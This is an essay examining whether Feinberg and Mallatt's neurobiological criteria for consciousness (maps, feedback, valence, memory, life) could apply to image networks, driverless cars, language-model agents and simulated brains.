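Most of the features describe how the parts of a brain work together, so they still make sense if "unit" replaces "neuron". The definitions of hierarchy and memory, for example, do not require living cells. A hierarchy is a series of stages that each process the previous stage's output, and memory is a stored trace of past input that affects later responses.

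The suggested minimum of 100,000 neurons is harder to apply to artificial networks. A unit in such a network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. A biological neuron does considerably more, so one neuron may be equivalent to many units. A language model also reuses the same units for every word it processes, and it isn't obvious whether to count them once or once per word.

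Synchronised oscillations raise a similar problem. Most operations on an ordinary digital chip keep time with a clock that ticks billions of times a second. This synchrony has little to do with rhythms in a brain, where some groups of cells fire together and others do not. Mallatt's 2021 list also includes codes made of "spike trains", or sequences of nerve impulses, but most artificial networks pass numbers between units. Requiring impulses would exclude these networks by definition, but almost any system would meet the criterion if Feinberg and Mallatt accepted any signal that carries information.

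### An image-recognition network

Many image-recognition networks are convolutional. A small filter, perhaps three pixels by three, moves across the picture and produces a number at each position, forming a grid that engineers call a channel. One filter might respond to vertical edges and another to patches of green. The next layer applies new filters to these channels, and later layers usually have smaller grids, in which each unit responds to a larger part of the picture. At the end, the network discards the position information and gives a score to each category it was trained to recognize, such as "beagle" or "teapot".

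Such a network has many levels, and its early layers contain maps in the strict sense, because neighbouring points in the picture activate neighbouring points in each grid. But it has almost none of the other features on the list. It receives only pictures, keeps no trace of the last picture when the next one arrives, and controls no movement.

The network also has no feedback in the relevant sense. During training, backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to an error. The resulting changes to the connections affect later responses, not the response to the current picture, and they stop when training ends. A nematode has no such maps, but it does better than this network on memory, feedback and control of movement.

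### A driverless car

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes how a driverless car can combine data from cameras, lidar and radar in one overhead map. The map is a grid along the ground, aligned with the car's position and direction.

Suppose a camera detects a cyclist 30 degrees to the left, and the software estimates that the cyclist is 20 metres away. The cyclist is then about 17 metres ahead and 10 metres to the left, or roughly 35 cells forward and 20 across if each cell of the grid covers half a metre. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, adds the heights of the points it detects there, and radar adds evidence about speed. Bispo (2025), in *FIN*, combines cameras and radar in a grid like this because cameras provide rich detail and radar provides accurate distances.

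The grid closely resembles the aligned maps in a fish's tectum and is more orderly than any map of smell. The car's software combines earlier observations with current ones and uses the result to steer and brake. With a stored road map, the car can drive to a place that none of its sensors can detect, the ability that Feinberg and Mallatt think consciousness evolved to provide.

Feinberg and Mallatt could object that cameras, lidar and radar are hardly separate senses, since all three detect electromagnetic waves from distant surfaces. Mallatt's version of the premise lists vision, touch, smell, taste and hearing, and requires maps of the body as well as the surroundings. A self-driving car has little that resembles a body map. But engineers could cover the bodywork with pressure sensors and add microphones, and it would be surprising if those additions gave the car experiences.

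The feedback criterion gives a better reason for doubt. The textbook describes one design in which each cell of the grid gathers the camera features that match its position. The grid therefore influences what it receives, but this need not change how the earlier stages process the camera image. The textbook also describes an emergency braking system that reads raw radar. Such a system could stop the car without using the shared map, much as a reflex can pull a hand from a flame before the person feels pain.

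### A language model acting as an agent

A large language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. To make the model an agent, engineers add software that carries out the commands in its output, such as running a search or moving a robot, and returns the results to the model as input. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network built around an operation called attention.

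Attention lets the model combine information from different tokens. For the token it is processing, the model scores each earlier token and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. For example, the usual formula turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The model then uses these weights to average the information stored for those tokens. What counts as relevant therefore depends on the context, as it does for an animal.

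Selective attention in animals also saves energy by limiting what the brain processes. A standard transformer calculates a score for every available token, including those it then gives almost no weight, so the weighting itself does not reduce computation.

A transformer also has no single focus. The small one trained in *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) has 12 layers with 16 attention "heads" in each, so it computes 192 separate sets of weights for every token. Some heads may give a word a large weight while others give it almost none. Nothing in the design corresponds to arousal, which makes an animal more or less alert as a whole. Calling the operation "attention" is therefore misleading, though the operation does meet part of the requirement because it favours some inputs over others.

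It is also unclear whether the model has reciprocal connections. While it processes one token, signals run only from the lowest layer to the highest, which is why Rathi and colleagues call their model "feed-forward". But the token it produces becomes part of the next input, so the highest layer does affect the lowest one a moment later.

This loop carries little information. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while each layer of even Rathi and colleagues' small model produces 784 numbers. Later tokens can also use stored results from earlier tokens but cannot change them. In a brain, a higher station can alter a lower station's response to a stimulus while that response is still going on.

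The loop can still have a large effect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, as it moved through a maze-like grid. Before the reasoning, the activity held more information about the layout of the grid and about moves several steps ahead. The model's own written reasoning reorganised this activity, which afterwards held more information about the next move.

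If any loop counts as a reciprocal connection, then a language model that reads its own output has reciprocal connections, and so does a thermostat. An ordinary transformer has none if the term requires higher levels to change how lower levels process the same input. This stricter reading fits Feinberg and Mallatt's descriptions better, since they require "extensive reciprocal communication" within and between the pathways for different senses.

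However, engineers have long built networks with connections of this stricter kind. Any such network has a feedforward equivalent. If a network with loops runs for five steps, an engineer can copy it into five successive layers with the same weights and get the same output. No test of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two networks, and in 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this fact to criticise theories that tie consciousness to recurrent wiring. Mallatt answers that purely feedforward systems are so much bulkier, more fragile and more energy-hungry that natural selection would never produce them. This is a good answer for animals, but it doesn't apply to machines, because engineers can build inefficient systems.

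The table gives a verdict on each system. It assumes a language model that can also process images and sound.

| Feature | Image-recognition network | Language-model agent | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | Met: early layers keep the picture's layout | Partly met: its activity reflects spatial relations, but not always in an ordered layout | Met: an overhead grid of the surroundings |
| Levels | Met: many layers | Met: many layers | Met: several stages from sensor to grid to action |
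| Feedback | Not met: signals run only forwards | Partly met: output returns as input | Partly met: earlier observations affect the current grid |
| Several senses converging | Not met: pictures only | Partly met: images, sound and text mix, but not in one map of space | Met, if camera, lidar and radar count as separate senses |
| Valence | Not met: nothing marks a picture as good or bad | Undefined: depends on whether trained preferences count | Undefined: depends on whether penalties for bad routes count |
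| Attention and arousal | Not met: it processes every picture in the same way | Partly met: it weights inputs but has no arousal | Partly met: it can weight inputs but has no arousal |
| Memory | Not met: nothing carries over between pictures | Met: earlier text and saved notes | Met: earlier observations and stored maps |
| Control of movement | Not met: it only labels pictures | Partly met: it can send commands to a robot | Met: it steers and brakes |
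| Number of neurons | Undefined: one unit is not equivalent to one neuron | Undefined: the same | Undefined: the same |
| Synchronised oscillations | Undefined: a chip's clock does a different job | Undefined: the same | Undefined: the same |

The driverless car fits the criteria better than the language model does, though people are far more likely to wonder whether a chatbot is conscious. In one way this is a strength of the theory, since fluent language does not count as a sign of experience. But few people think that driverless cars have visual experiences, as fish may, and this list of features gives little reason to deny that they do.

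### Moving the units around

Most of the verdicts on whether artificial systems have maps depend on what "map" means when there is no tissue. Suppose an engineer builds the image-recognition network as a physical circuit, with one component for each unit, and arranges the components so that each grid in the network is also a grid on the board. A colleague then moves every component to a random place but keeps every wire attached. The network still gives the same answers, but the layout of the board no longer matches the picture.

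The mathematics is simple for a network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between its input and its output:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + …

Here x is the input, and each term is one unit's contribution. The unit's incoming weights are w, its outgoing weight is a, b is a constant, and σ is the simple rule the unit applies. Reordering the units only reorders the terms in the sum, so the total stays the same.

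*Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) gives the general rule that a network with many layers still computes the same function if someone reorders the units in a layer and rearranges the connection weights to match. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) notes that the channels of a convolutional network can be reordered too. The positions within each channel can also move if every connection moves with them, but an engineer could then no longer describe the network as a filter sliding across a picture.

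Randomly rearranging a brain's neurons in the same way would disrupt any processing that depends on timing, because nerve signals are slow. At 1 metre per second, a detour of 1 centimetre adds 10 milliseconds, which is two fifths of a cycle in a rhythm of 40 cycles per second. But layout matters here only because it affects when signals arrive. If someone could shuffle the neurons and correct all the delays, the rest of the brain would receive the same signals at the same times.

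If Feinberg and Mallatt's criterion concerns physical layout, almost no current AI system meets it. On a general-purpose chip, a network's unit has no fixed location. Its activity is a number that moves between memory and processors, and neighbouring cells in the car's grid need not be neighbours on the chip. On this reading the car has no map, although even a cheap camera's light sensor has an excellent one, because its pixels are laid out in the same arrangement as the image that falls on them.

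The physical reading also has the strange consequence that two chips could run the same network and respond identically to every input, yet only one would meet the criterion, because their wires were laid out differently. Feinberg and Mallatt can't easily adopt this reading, because they count smell as a mapped sense even though it lacks spatial order.

Alternatively, the criterion could concern relations among signals. Units that respond to neighbouring points in the picture still have similar responses and connections after the shuffle, so on this reading the scrambled board still has its map. The car's grid also counts as a map, whatever chip it runs on.

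*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes another change that makes no difference to the output. For some common types of unit, doubling the incoming weights and the constant while halving the outgoing weights doubles the unit's activity but leaves the network's output and the unit's correlation with other units the same. The map would therefore have to be defined by something like the pattern of correlations rather than the raw levels of activity.

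The relational reading is better, because the rest of a brain or network responds to the signals it receives and not to where they came from. This reading also accounts for smell and doesn't make experience depend on the arrangement of wires. But it makes maps much easier for a machine to have, which is a disadvantage for Feinberg and Mallatt.

### Networks trained to form brain-like maps

Engineers can also give a network an artificial version of the brain's layout. In *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019), researchers assigned each unit in one layer of an image-recognition network a random position on a two-dimensional "tissue map". During training, they penalised the network if the similarity between units' responses varied with distance differently than in macaque brain recordings.

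Rathi and colleagues applied a similar idea to their language model. They arranged the 784 units of each layer in a grid of 28 by 28 and added a spatial penalty to the usual training for predicting the next word:

penalty = ½(1 − corr(r, d))

For each pair of units, r measures how similarly they respond, and d is larger when they are closer together. The penalty is 0 if closeness and similarity match perfectly, ½ if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exactly opposed.

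After the model was trained on text from a collection of 10 billion tokens, its units that preferred verbs or nouns formed clusters. On a scale where 1 means complete clustering, the model scored 0.48, and an otherwise identical model without the spatial penalty scored 0.11. When Rathi and colleagues blurred the activity to imitate the low resolution of a brain scan, the scores rose to 0.81 and 0.60 respectively, compared with 0.96 for human brain data. The blurring accounts for part of the resemblance, since it also increased clustering in the model without the penalty. The spatial penalty reduced the score on a grammar test from 0.76 to 0.71 but raised the score on a set of other language tasks from 0.65 to 0.68.

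In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) used a different penalty. They arranged each layer's connection weights on a sheet, blurred the sheet, and rewarded the network for keeping the original sheet similar to the blurred version. This worked for image and language networks. In one comparison, an image network's performance fell by 3 per cent, against 6 per cent for an earlier method, though the strongest setting they tried reduced performance by 25 per cent.

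Feinberg and Mallatt require maps of a sense organ, and clusters of nouns and verbs don't qualify. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) came much closer in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They started with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that processes images, sound and text, and placed its units on one continuous sheet. The units for vision and hearing lay side by side, next to those of the language module that combines them. They then trained the model on 4,364 videos with a spatial penalty like the one Rathi and colleagues used.

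AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for maps as researchers do in people, by showing the model rotating wedges and shrinking rings and noting which position each unit preferred. Part of the sheet had developed smooth retinotopic maps without being trained to produce them. The hearing section had developed a map of pitch.

They also found clusters that responded to faces. Suppressing the most face-selective tenth of the vision units almost eliminated the model's ability to identify faces but left its recognition of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. When they activated 15 per cent of the face-selective units, the model's output indicated a face in nearly every picture.

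This network has maps from two senses, a hierarchy and a place where the senses combine, so Feinberg and Mallatt's 2019 remark about the limits of artificial intelligence now seems dated. The network still falls short of a fish's tectum. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test whether a sound and a light from the left activate the same part of the sheet. The visual maps also lack some features of human visual maps, such as the pinwheel patterns formed by cells that prefer different orientations.

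The comparison with the ordinary version of the model bears directly on the shuffling argument. On a test that requires images, sound and text together, the model with maps got 43.78 per cent of the answers right, and a version with the same training but no spatial penalty got 43.70 per cent. The scores are similar partly because AlKhamissi and colleagues trained both versions to reproduce the original model's answers. Even so, brain-like maps seem to have made no measurable difference to what the model could do.

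These sheets also exist only as coordinates that the training program uses to calculate the penalty, but the chip does not arrange the units that way. Rathi and colleagues gave the units new random positions in each layer, because otherwise the model reduced the penalty by copying the same pattern from layer to layer. If physical layout matters, these networks have only a description of a map. If relations between units matter instead, the penalty has changed them somewhat by making groups of units respond more alike, but ordinary networks already had relations of this kind.

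### Spatial relations inside language models

Language models are a harder test of the relational reading, because many of them receive no sensory input except text. Researchers usually look for spatial information in a model with a probe, a small program trained to predict something from the model's internal activity. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), for example, researchers gave Llama-2 models the names of places and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude.

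In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Simple probes identified the relation almost perfectly. Tehenan and colleagues then asked whether opposite relations corresponded to opposite directions in the model's activity, as they would in a tidy map of space.

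| Pair of relations | Angle from exact opposites, full activity | Angle after reduction to a few main dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 15° | 5° |
| Above and below | 63° | 12° |
| In front and behind | 84° | 6° |

These figures are for layer 24. In the full activity, only the directions for "left" and "right" were nearly opposite, while those for "in front" and "behind" were almost unrelated. The tidy arrangement appeared when Tehenan and colleagues kept only the few dimensions along which the relations differed most. A researcher can therefore extract an orderly space from the model, but most of the model's activity doesn't follow that order.

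A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, tested this by interfering with the activity of small GPT-2 models. One model had learned to predict the steps of random walks on a grid. Its early layers relied on the record of past directions, but by the middle layers the model had combined these directions into something like coordinates and no longer needed the record. Another model, first trained to produce shortest paths, still relied on the path itself after further training on random walks. Similar networks may therefore form a map or not, depending on their training.

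Arghal and colleagues found a coarse map in GPT-OSS-20B that preserved the approximate positions of the agent and its goal. But they showed the model the whole grid at every step, partly because language-model agents did poorly when they could see only part of it. With a partial view, even the leading models they tried kept returning to places they had already visited. By Feinberg and Mallatt's account, a mental map should help an agent that can see only part of its surroundings.

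*From Perception to Action* (2026), a survey of AI agents that deal with physical space, traces several common failures, such as confusing one frame of reference with another, to a lack of spatial grounding. It reports that agents do better when their memory is an explicit map than when it is a general store of past information.

Language models thus have some map-like relations, but mostly these don't work as well as an animal's map. This difference is one of degree, and the relational reading sets no cut-off. If any structure that a probe can extract is enough, many systems that Feinberg and Mallatt never meant to count will qualify. If the map must be detailed and guide movement through real surroundings, most language models fail, but the driverless car still passes.

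### Reward and valence

Feinberg and Mallatt treat the ability to learn new behaviour from reward and punishment as the sign of good and bad feelings, and engineers train many machines this way. In reinforcement learning, a program gives the system a number, called the reward, after it acts. The program then adjusts the system's connections so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely. Companies also train language models this way, often using people's ratings of the models' answers.

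Many of these systems also estimate future reward. Suppose a robot predicts a total reward of 5 from its current position. It moves, receives a reward of 2 and predicts 4 more from its new position, which it multiplies by 0.9 because later rewards count for slightly less. The prediction error is 2 + (0.9 × 4) − 5 = 0.6. The move turned out slightly better than predicted, so training makes the robot more likely to repeat it. Some dopamine neurons in mammals similarly fire more when a reward is better than expected.

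The reward used in training is a poor match for valence coding. It usually comes from a separate program, and it typically stops when training ends. A finished language model normally receives no reward when it answers a question, though its earlier rewards still influence the answer. In a fly or a fish, valence neurons respond to good and bad things throughout the animal's life. A learned estimate of future reward is a better candidate if the system still uses it to choose between actions after training.

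Even then, it isn't clear what makes the number good or bad. Suppose a game always lasts 100 moves and the player loses 5 points on most of them. Adding 10 points to every move turns those losses into gains of 5, but the best strategy stays the same. A machine that learned to play perfectly under either scoring system would make the same moves, so we couldn't tell from its behaviour whether the game was mostly rewarding or mostly punishing. Pleasure and pain don't seem interchangeable in this way. Animals also have partly separate circuits for approach and avoidance, which gives the difference a physical basis that a single number lacks.

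An engineer could copy valence coding by using separate signals for gains and losses. Mallatt mentions four "circuit motifs for valence coding" in the brain, and there is no obvious reason a machine couldn't have the same patterns of connection. Feinberg's definition of valence covers responses as well as experiences, so many machines already meet it. That is a good reason not to treat valence in this sense as evidence of feeling.

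Approach behaviour is not strong evidence either. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some grids that had no door to unlock. The agent gained nothing by collecting the key, but it collected it in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The same behaviour might look like wanting the key if an animal did it, but the agent is a language model, and a simpler explanation is that keys are usually important in the texts and games it learned from.

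The same problem affects a common test of emotion in animals. In the judgment bias test, researchers teach an animal that one signal means a reward and another does not, then show it a signal in between. Feinberg and Mallatt cite bumblebees that were more likely to treat the ambiguous signal as promising just after an unexpected taste of a reward. A programmer could produce this result with one extra rule that raises the estimated chance of a reward when another has just been received.

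Feinberg and Mallatt claim that an animal that remembers a reward must have felt it. If this were true of any system, a robot trained by reinforcement learning would also have felt its rewards, but they limit the claim to animals and accept that computers can learn without consciousness. On their view, then, learning from reward cannot be enough by itself for feeling, even in an animal, and something else about animals has to explain why their learning involves it.

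### When engineers can add the features

The features still separate some machines from others. An image-recognition network lacks most of them, and a driverless car has several. But Mallatt predicts that the features will vary together in animals, whereas a machine can easily have some without the others. The image-recognition network has maps but no memory, and the language model has memory but lacks a detailed map of its surroundings. This suggests that the features do not inherently depend on one another, which fits the more mundane explanation that they vary together in animals because active animals need the whole set.

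Engineers can also add a feature to a machine that lacks it. Brain-like topography takes one extra term in training, and AlKhamissi and colleagues say their method could in principle work for any model that combines several kinds of input. *InsightMap* (2026) describes a navigation agent with an explicit map and a memory that links past views to places on it. During training, the agent also learns to predict what the map will look like after its next action. The designers leave this step out when the agent navigates, so it has this form of prediction only during training.

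An engineer could combine these parts in one robot, with a fused map of its surroundings, two-way connections between levels, separate signals for gains and losses, and a memory for places. Most of the components already exist. On the relational reading of maps, such a robot could have every feature that makes sense without neurons. Feinberg and Mallatt could object that it had too little of each feature, but they have set no minimum for anything except the number of neurons.

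If the robot's features produce experience, an engineer's reasons for adding them are irrelevant, just as an artificial heart pumps blood whatever its designer had in mind. If the features only accompany experience in animals, an engineer who copies them may leave out whatever produces it. Feinberg and Mallatt's comparison of animals does not show which of these is true.

A high score on Feinberg and Mallatt's list is weaker evidence of consciousness in a machine than in an animal, because a machine's designers may know the list and build to it, whereas no species evolved maps or memory in order to meet it. A low score isn't strong evidence that a machine lacks consciousness, because nobody has shown that the features are necessary. If a robot had all of them, Feinberg and Mallatt could deny that it was conscious only on the grounds that it was not alive.

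## Whether a conscious system must be alive

In 2020 Feinberg and Mallatt condensed their theory into a formula: "Life + Special neurobiological features → Phenomenal consciousness".

Feinberg and Mallatt define life by features that even a single cell has. A membrane separates the cell from its surroundings, and inside it the cell turns food into energy and new material, keeps its chemistry steady and copies itself. The membrane matters most to their argument because it gives the organism a body of its own, and an individual body "ultimately allows an individual perspective". If a brain evolves inside that body, the brain's activity belongs to that organism alone, as its digestion does, so any experience the brain produces will be private.

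This explains why one animal cannot feel another's pain, but the explanation doesn't depend on the animal being alive. A robot also has an inside and an outside, and its internal states belong only to it.

Living things, unlike robots, must keep working to survive, so events can be good or bad for them. Acid harms a bacterium no matter how anyone scores the result, whereas an engineer can sometimes add the same amount to every reward a machine receives without changing what it does. Feinberg and Mallatt count self-maintenance among the features of life and could have based an argument about good and bad feelings on it. That argument would apply less obviously to sight, since seeing a blue wall need not be good or bad for anyone. Bacteria also maintain themselves and can be harmed, but Feinberg and Mallatt think they feel nothing.

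Like the list of features, the formula gives only what is enough for consciousness, not what is necessary. Mallatt says he worded a third premise of the theory, "All known conscious entities are alive", to avoid deciding whether life is an absolute requirement. The premise is true, but every known conscious entity also contains carbon and has ancestors that lived in the sea. To show that life is the property that matters, Feinberg and Mallatt would have to explain how living brains produce experience, which they believe they have done.

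### Weak emergence and the explanatory gap

The philosopher Joseph Levine named the explanatory gap in 1983. Neuroscientists can describe the nerve fibres that fire when someone is in pain, but the description does not explain why their firing hurts. David Chalmers, another philosopher, later called the question of why brain activity comes with experience the hard problem of consciousness. He contrasted it with "easy" problems, such as how a brain learns, pays attention or controls behaviour. Those may take decades to solve, but researchers know what a solution would look like.

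Feinberg and Mallatt think that emergence closes the gap. A traffic jam is weakly emergent because, although no single car is a jam, anyone who knew what every driver was doing could work out that one would form. A strongly emergent property is one that nobody could work out from the parts, even knowing everything about them. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is strongly emergent and needs new fundamental laws, while Feinberg and Mallatt think it is weakly emergent.

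Feinberg and Mallatt compare six general marks of emergence with their list of special neurobiological features. The six marks are many interacting parts, functions that only the whole system has, levels built on one another, influence running both ways between levels, constraints that the whole places on its parts, and more than one route to the same result. They find that conscious brains show all six to an extreme degree, and conclude that consciousness differs from other emergent properties only in degree, although the difference is large enough to look like a difference in kind.

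Like brains, weather systems have emergent properties, as Feinberg and Mallatt point out, but that is no reason to think that storms feel anything. The comparison shows that a complex brain will have many emergent properties, such as coordinated movement, but not that experience emerges in the same way.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore, reviewing Feinberg and Mallatt's first book in *Untestable claims and the evolution of consciousness* (2016), thinks their position is unstable. She says that if consciousness is something more than perceiving and learning, it makes sense to ask when it appeared and what it is for, but nobody can explain how it affects the body. If it is nothing more than those processes, she says, someone who has explained how nervous systems evolved has only to explain why people believe there is more to it. Blackmore says that Feinberg and Mallatt "wriggle between" these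 two views. They claim an unbroken continuity between experience and ordinary life processes, but they also write of brains "generating" consciousness and give it a date of origin.

Weak emergence gives Feinberg and Mallatt a fair answer to this. Life is just chemistry, yet it began at some point, and biologists can ask what metabolism is for. They treat consciousness as a property of the whole system, and in 2020 they criticised the neuroscientist Roger Sperry for describing it as something non-material that commands the brain from the top.

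Blackmore's other complaints are harder to answer. She says there is no way to tell whether reflexes lack consciousness, or whether a sensory hierarchy needs at least four levels. Mallatt's proposal to test the theory's premises in people partly answers her, but it would not cover animals or machines that cannot report what they experience.

An example that Feinberg and Mallatt themselves use poses a bigger problem. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel who knew all the chemistry of ammonia and everything about the brain. The archangel could predict what ammonia would do to the lining of the nose and to the nerves, but not what it would smell like. Feinberg and Mallatt "fully agree", but they say this leaves only an "experiential gap" between describing an experience and having it, which is no threat to science.

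Feinberg and Mallatt are right that reading about a smell does not produce it, but Broad's point was about prediction. His imagined archangel could work out from the properties of water molecules that water flows. If the smell of ammonia emerged weakly from the activity of neurons, the archangel should be able to predict the smell from that activity too.

In 2025 Feinberg divided the gap into two questions, why experience is personal and why each experience feels the way it does. He answers the second by saying that different experiences come from different circuits. That explains why seeing red is unlike being pricked by a pin, but not why one circuit produces red and another green. If the two colours changed places, different circuits would still produce different experiences.

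Villarreal argues that the "experiential gap" is Levine's explanatory gap under another name. On this reading, Feinberg and Mallatt have described what the parts of the brain do, which belongs to the easy problems, and mistaken that for a solution to the hard problem. They explain the gap by saying that consciousness is an emergent feature of living brains, which draws the charge of circularity because how consciousness emerges from brains is what they had to explain.

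Villarreal suggests two replies that would fit the rest of the theory. Feinberg and Mallatt could stop claiming to have solved the hard problem and present their work as an account of the easy ones. Or they could say that consciousness is reducible in principle to interactions among neurons, but that the calculation is far too large for anyone to carry out. Villarreal objects that the second reply would replace one mystery with another and give no reason to prefer weak emergence to strong. It also misses the point of the hard problem, which is to explain how interactions among neurons could amount to consciousness. We understand how moving air can amount to a wind even though nobody can calculate next year's weather in detail.

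Ogusa and Niikawa (2024), in *New Biological Naturalism on Consciousness*, read the theory more sympathetically, placing it close to type-B physicalism. On this view, an experience is a brain process, but people know about it in two different ways and cannot deduce one description from the other. Feinberg and Mallatt attribute this gap to two limits. A person's experience never reveals the neurons that produce it, and an observer who studies those neurons never has the experience. They give an evolutionary reason for the first limit, which is that an animal benefits from attending to the world and its body but not from watching its own neurons.

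Ogusa and Niikawa think this leads to a dilemma. If the two limits explain what is peculiar about consciousness, they may involve something that physics does not cover. If the limits are ordinary physical facts, an unconscious robot could have them too. For example, a robot with cameras but no sensors on its own chips cannot detect what produces its camera readings, but this is not evidence about whether it has experiences.

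Feinberg and Mallatt's list of conscious animals rests on neural maps and learning, so it would lose little support if they gave up their claim to have explained how a brain produces experience. Their conclusions about machines would lose more, because without that explanation nobody can say which of the brain's properties a machine would have to copy, or whether being alive is one of them.

### Where Feinberg and Mallatt disagree

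According to Mallatt, Feinberg "flat-out insists" that life is necessary, because that is how the two defined their theory. Irwin and colleagues similarly define consciousness as a process by which "an animal" has experience. Defining a theory's subject this way does not settle whether a machine feels anything, just as defining flight as something only animals do would not stop aeroplanes from flying.

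By 2025 Feinberg no longer based his argument on the definition. He wrote that the substrate of living things, the material they are made of, is "likely to be an essential prerequisite" for sentience. He admitted that nobody can definitively predict whether artificial intelligence will become sentient, but guessed that a non-living system would not experience anything the way an animal does, because its parts are so different. Because this is a claim about the world that could be wrong, it is more useful than a definition.

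Mallatt would accept a sufficiently advanced machine as conscious. It would need to have all the special features and combine sight, sound, touch and chemical senses well enough to move about, find its own sustenance, survive in nature, reproduce and adapt to new environments over generations. In 2021 he thought no machine could do this in the foreseeable future "(millennia?)", so he agreed with Feinberg for practical purposes.

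Mallatt derives these conditions from what he thinks consciousness is for, but they are too strict as a test of whether an individual is conscious. Mules are almost always sterile, a patient with a feeding tube does not find her own food, and only populations adapt over generations. Bacteria feed themselves, survive, reproduce and adapt, yet on Mallatt's view they experience nothing, so the conditions test for life more than for consciousness. A machine that met them would have most of what Feinberg and Mallatt list under life, with different chemistry, so their disagreement may only be about whether such a machine would count as alive.

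Mallatt also allows that consciousness may be simpler than his theory implies, and compares it to flying, which an aeroplane achieves more simply than a bird. This comparison counts against his own conditions. An aeroplane can fly without feeding itself or laying eggs because all it needs to copy from a bird's wings is the lift they produce. If consciousness is like flight, a conscious machine would need only whatever produces experience, and most of Mallatt's other conditions would be unnecessary.

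### Do living parts matter?

Feinberg's main argument that consciousness requires living material is that every emergent property in biology depends on the parts of the system. The function of DNA depends on the nucleotides in its strands, and the function of lungs depends partly on the cells of their air sacs. He sees no reason why sentience should be different.

Feinberg's examples of DNA and lungs do not show that the parts of a conscious system must be alive. Lungs work because gases pass easily through their thin walls. Hospital machines can do the same job by passing a patient's blood along plastic membranes, which let oxygen in and carbon dioxide out but otherwise have almost nothing in common with living cells. In 2020, Feinberg and Mallatt allowed for such cases when they accepted that two systems with different parts can have the same emergent property if the parts share certain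 "key similarities". Feinberg therefore has to show that being alive is one of the key similarities for experience.

Mallatt and Feinberg hold that consciousness arose by three separate routes, but that physical, physiological and historical limits leave only a few physical forms it can take. The separate routes seem to favour machines, because if the brains of a fish, a fly and an octopus can all produce experience, perhaps a very different kind of system could too. Their position is a constrained version of multiple realizability, the idea that the same mental state can have different physical forms, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced in 1967. The classical version allows a nearly unlimited range of forms.

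The three routes differ mainly in how the brain is arranged. Fish, flies and octopuses all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and their neurons still signal with electrical pulses and pass chemicals across synapses. Comparing these animals can therefore show that consciousness does not need one particular brain arrangement, but it cannot show whether a system without neurons could be conscious, because all three groups have them.

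The constraints on evolution do not rule out a conscious silicon system either. History limits evolution because each generation has to be a small change from the one before, and every intermediate form has to survive. Engineers can start again with a new material, so the designs that could work are not limited to the few that evolution found.

Some philosophers would go further and deny that the three kinds of animal brain show multiple realizability at all. *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity* argues that the physical bases must differ in a way that is relevant to the mental state, so variation between nervous systems is not enough. It discusses ferrets whose optic nerve fibres experimenters had rerouted to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals learned to use the visual signals, but on this argument the change in the brain also changed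 the mental state, so the ferrets are not a clear case of sight having two physical bases.

Feinberg and Mallatt are open to this objection because of how they answered another. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that a mental state with many physical bases would not be a single kind of thing that science could study. Feinberg and Mallatt replied in 2020 that vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods share so many neural features that their consciousness counts as one kind. But the more features the three groups share, the more their nervous systems look like variants of one physical basis. Either way, these animals provide no evidence for or against consciousness in silicon.

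It also matters whether the whole system must be alive or only its parts. Ogusa and Niikawa note that Feinberg and Mallatt deliberately set robots and artificial intelligence aside in their main books, but that the line between organisms and artefacts has since become less clear. Researchers can now make brain organoids, which are small pieces of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. Some show synchronised activity, and others have grown eye-like structures that respond to light. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues connected living neurons in a dish to a simple computer game and reported that the cells learned to play it.

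These tissues have living parts, so they satisfy Feinberg's argument about material. But they do not feed or protect themselves, and it is doubtful that a sheet of cells in a dish is an individual organism with a body of its own. The argument that a body provides a point of view would exclude them, or at least leave their status in doubt. Feinberg and Mallatt treat life as a single ingredient, but their two arguments for it set different requirements.

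### A fruit fly in a computer

Unlike an organoid, a simulated brain can have an animal's wiring without any living cells. The best simulations so far are of the fruit fly, an animal that Feinberg and Mallatt count as conscious.

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of the fly's brain based on its wiring diagram. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and it drifts back towards rest between signals. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. The size of each push is:

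push = ± w × number of synapses

The value of w is the same throughout the brain. The sign depends on whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits its targets. The researchers inferred this from a machine-learning prediction of the chemical the neuron releases. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding.

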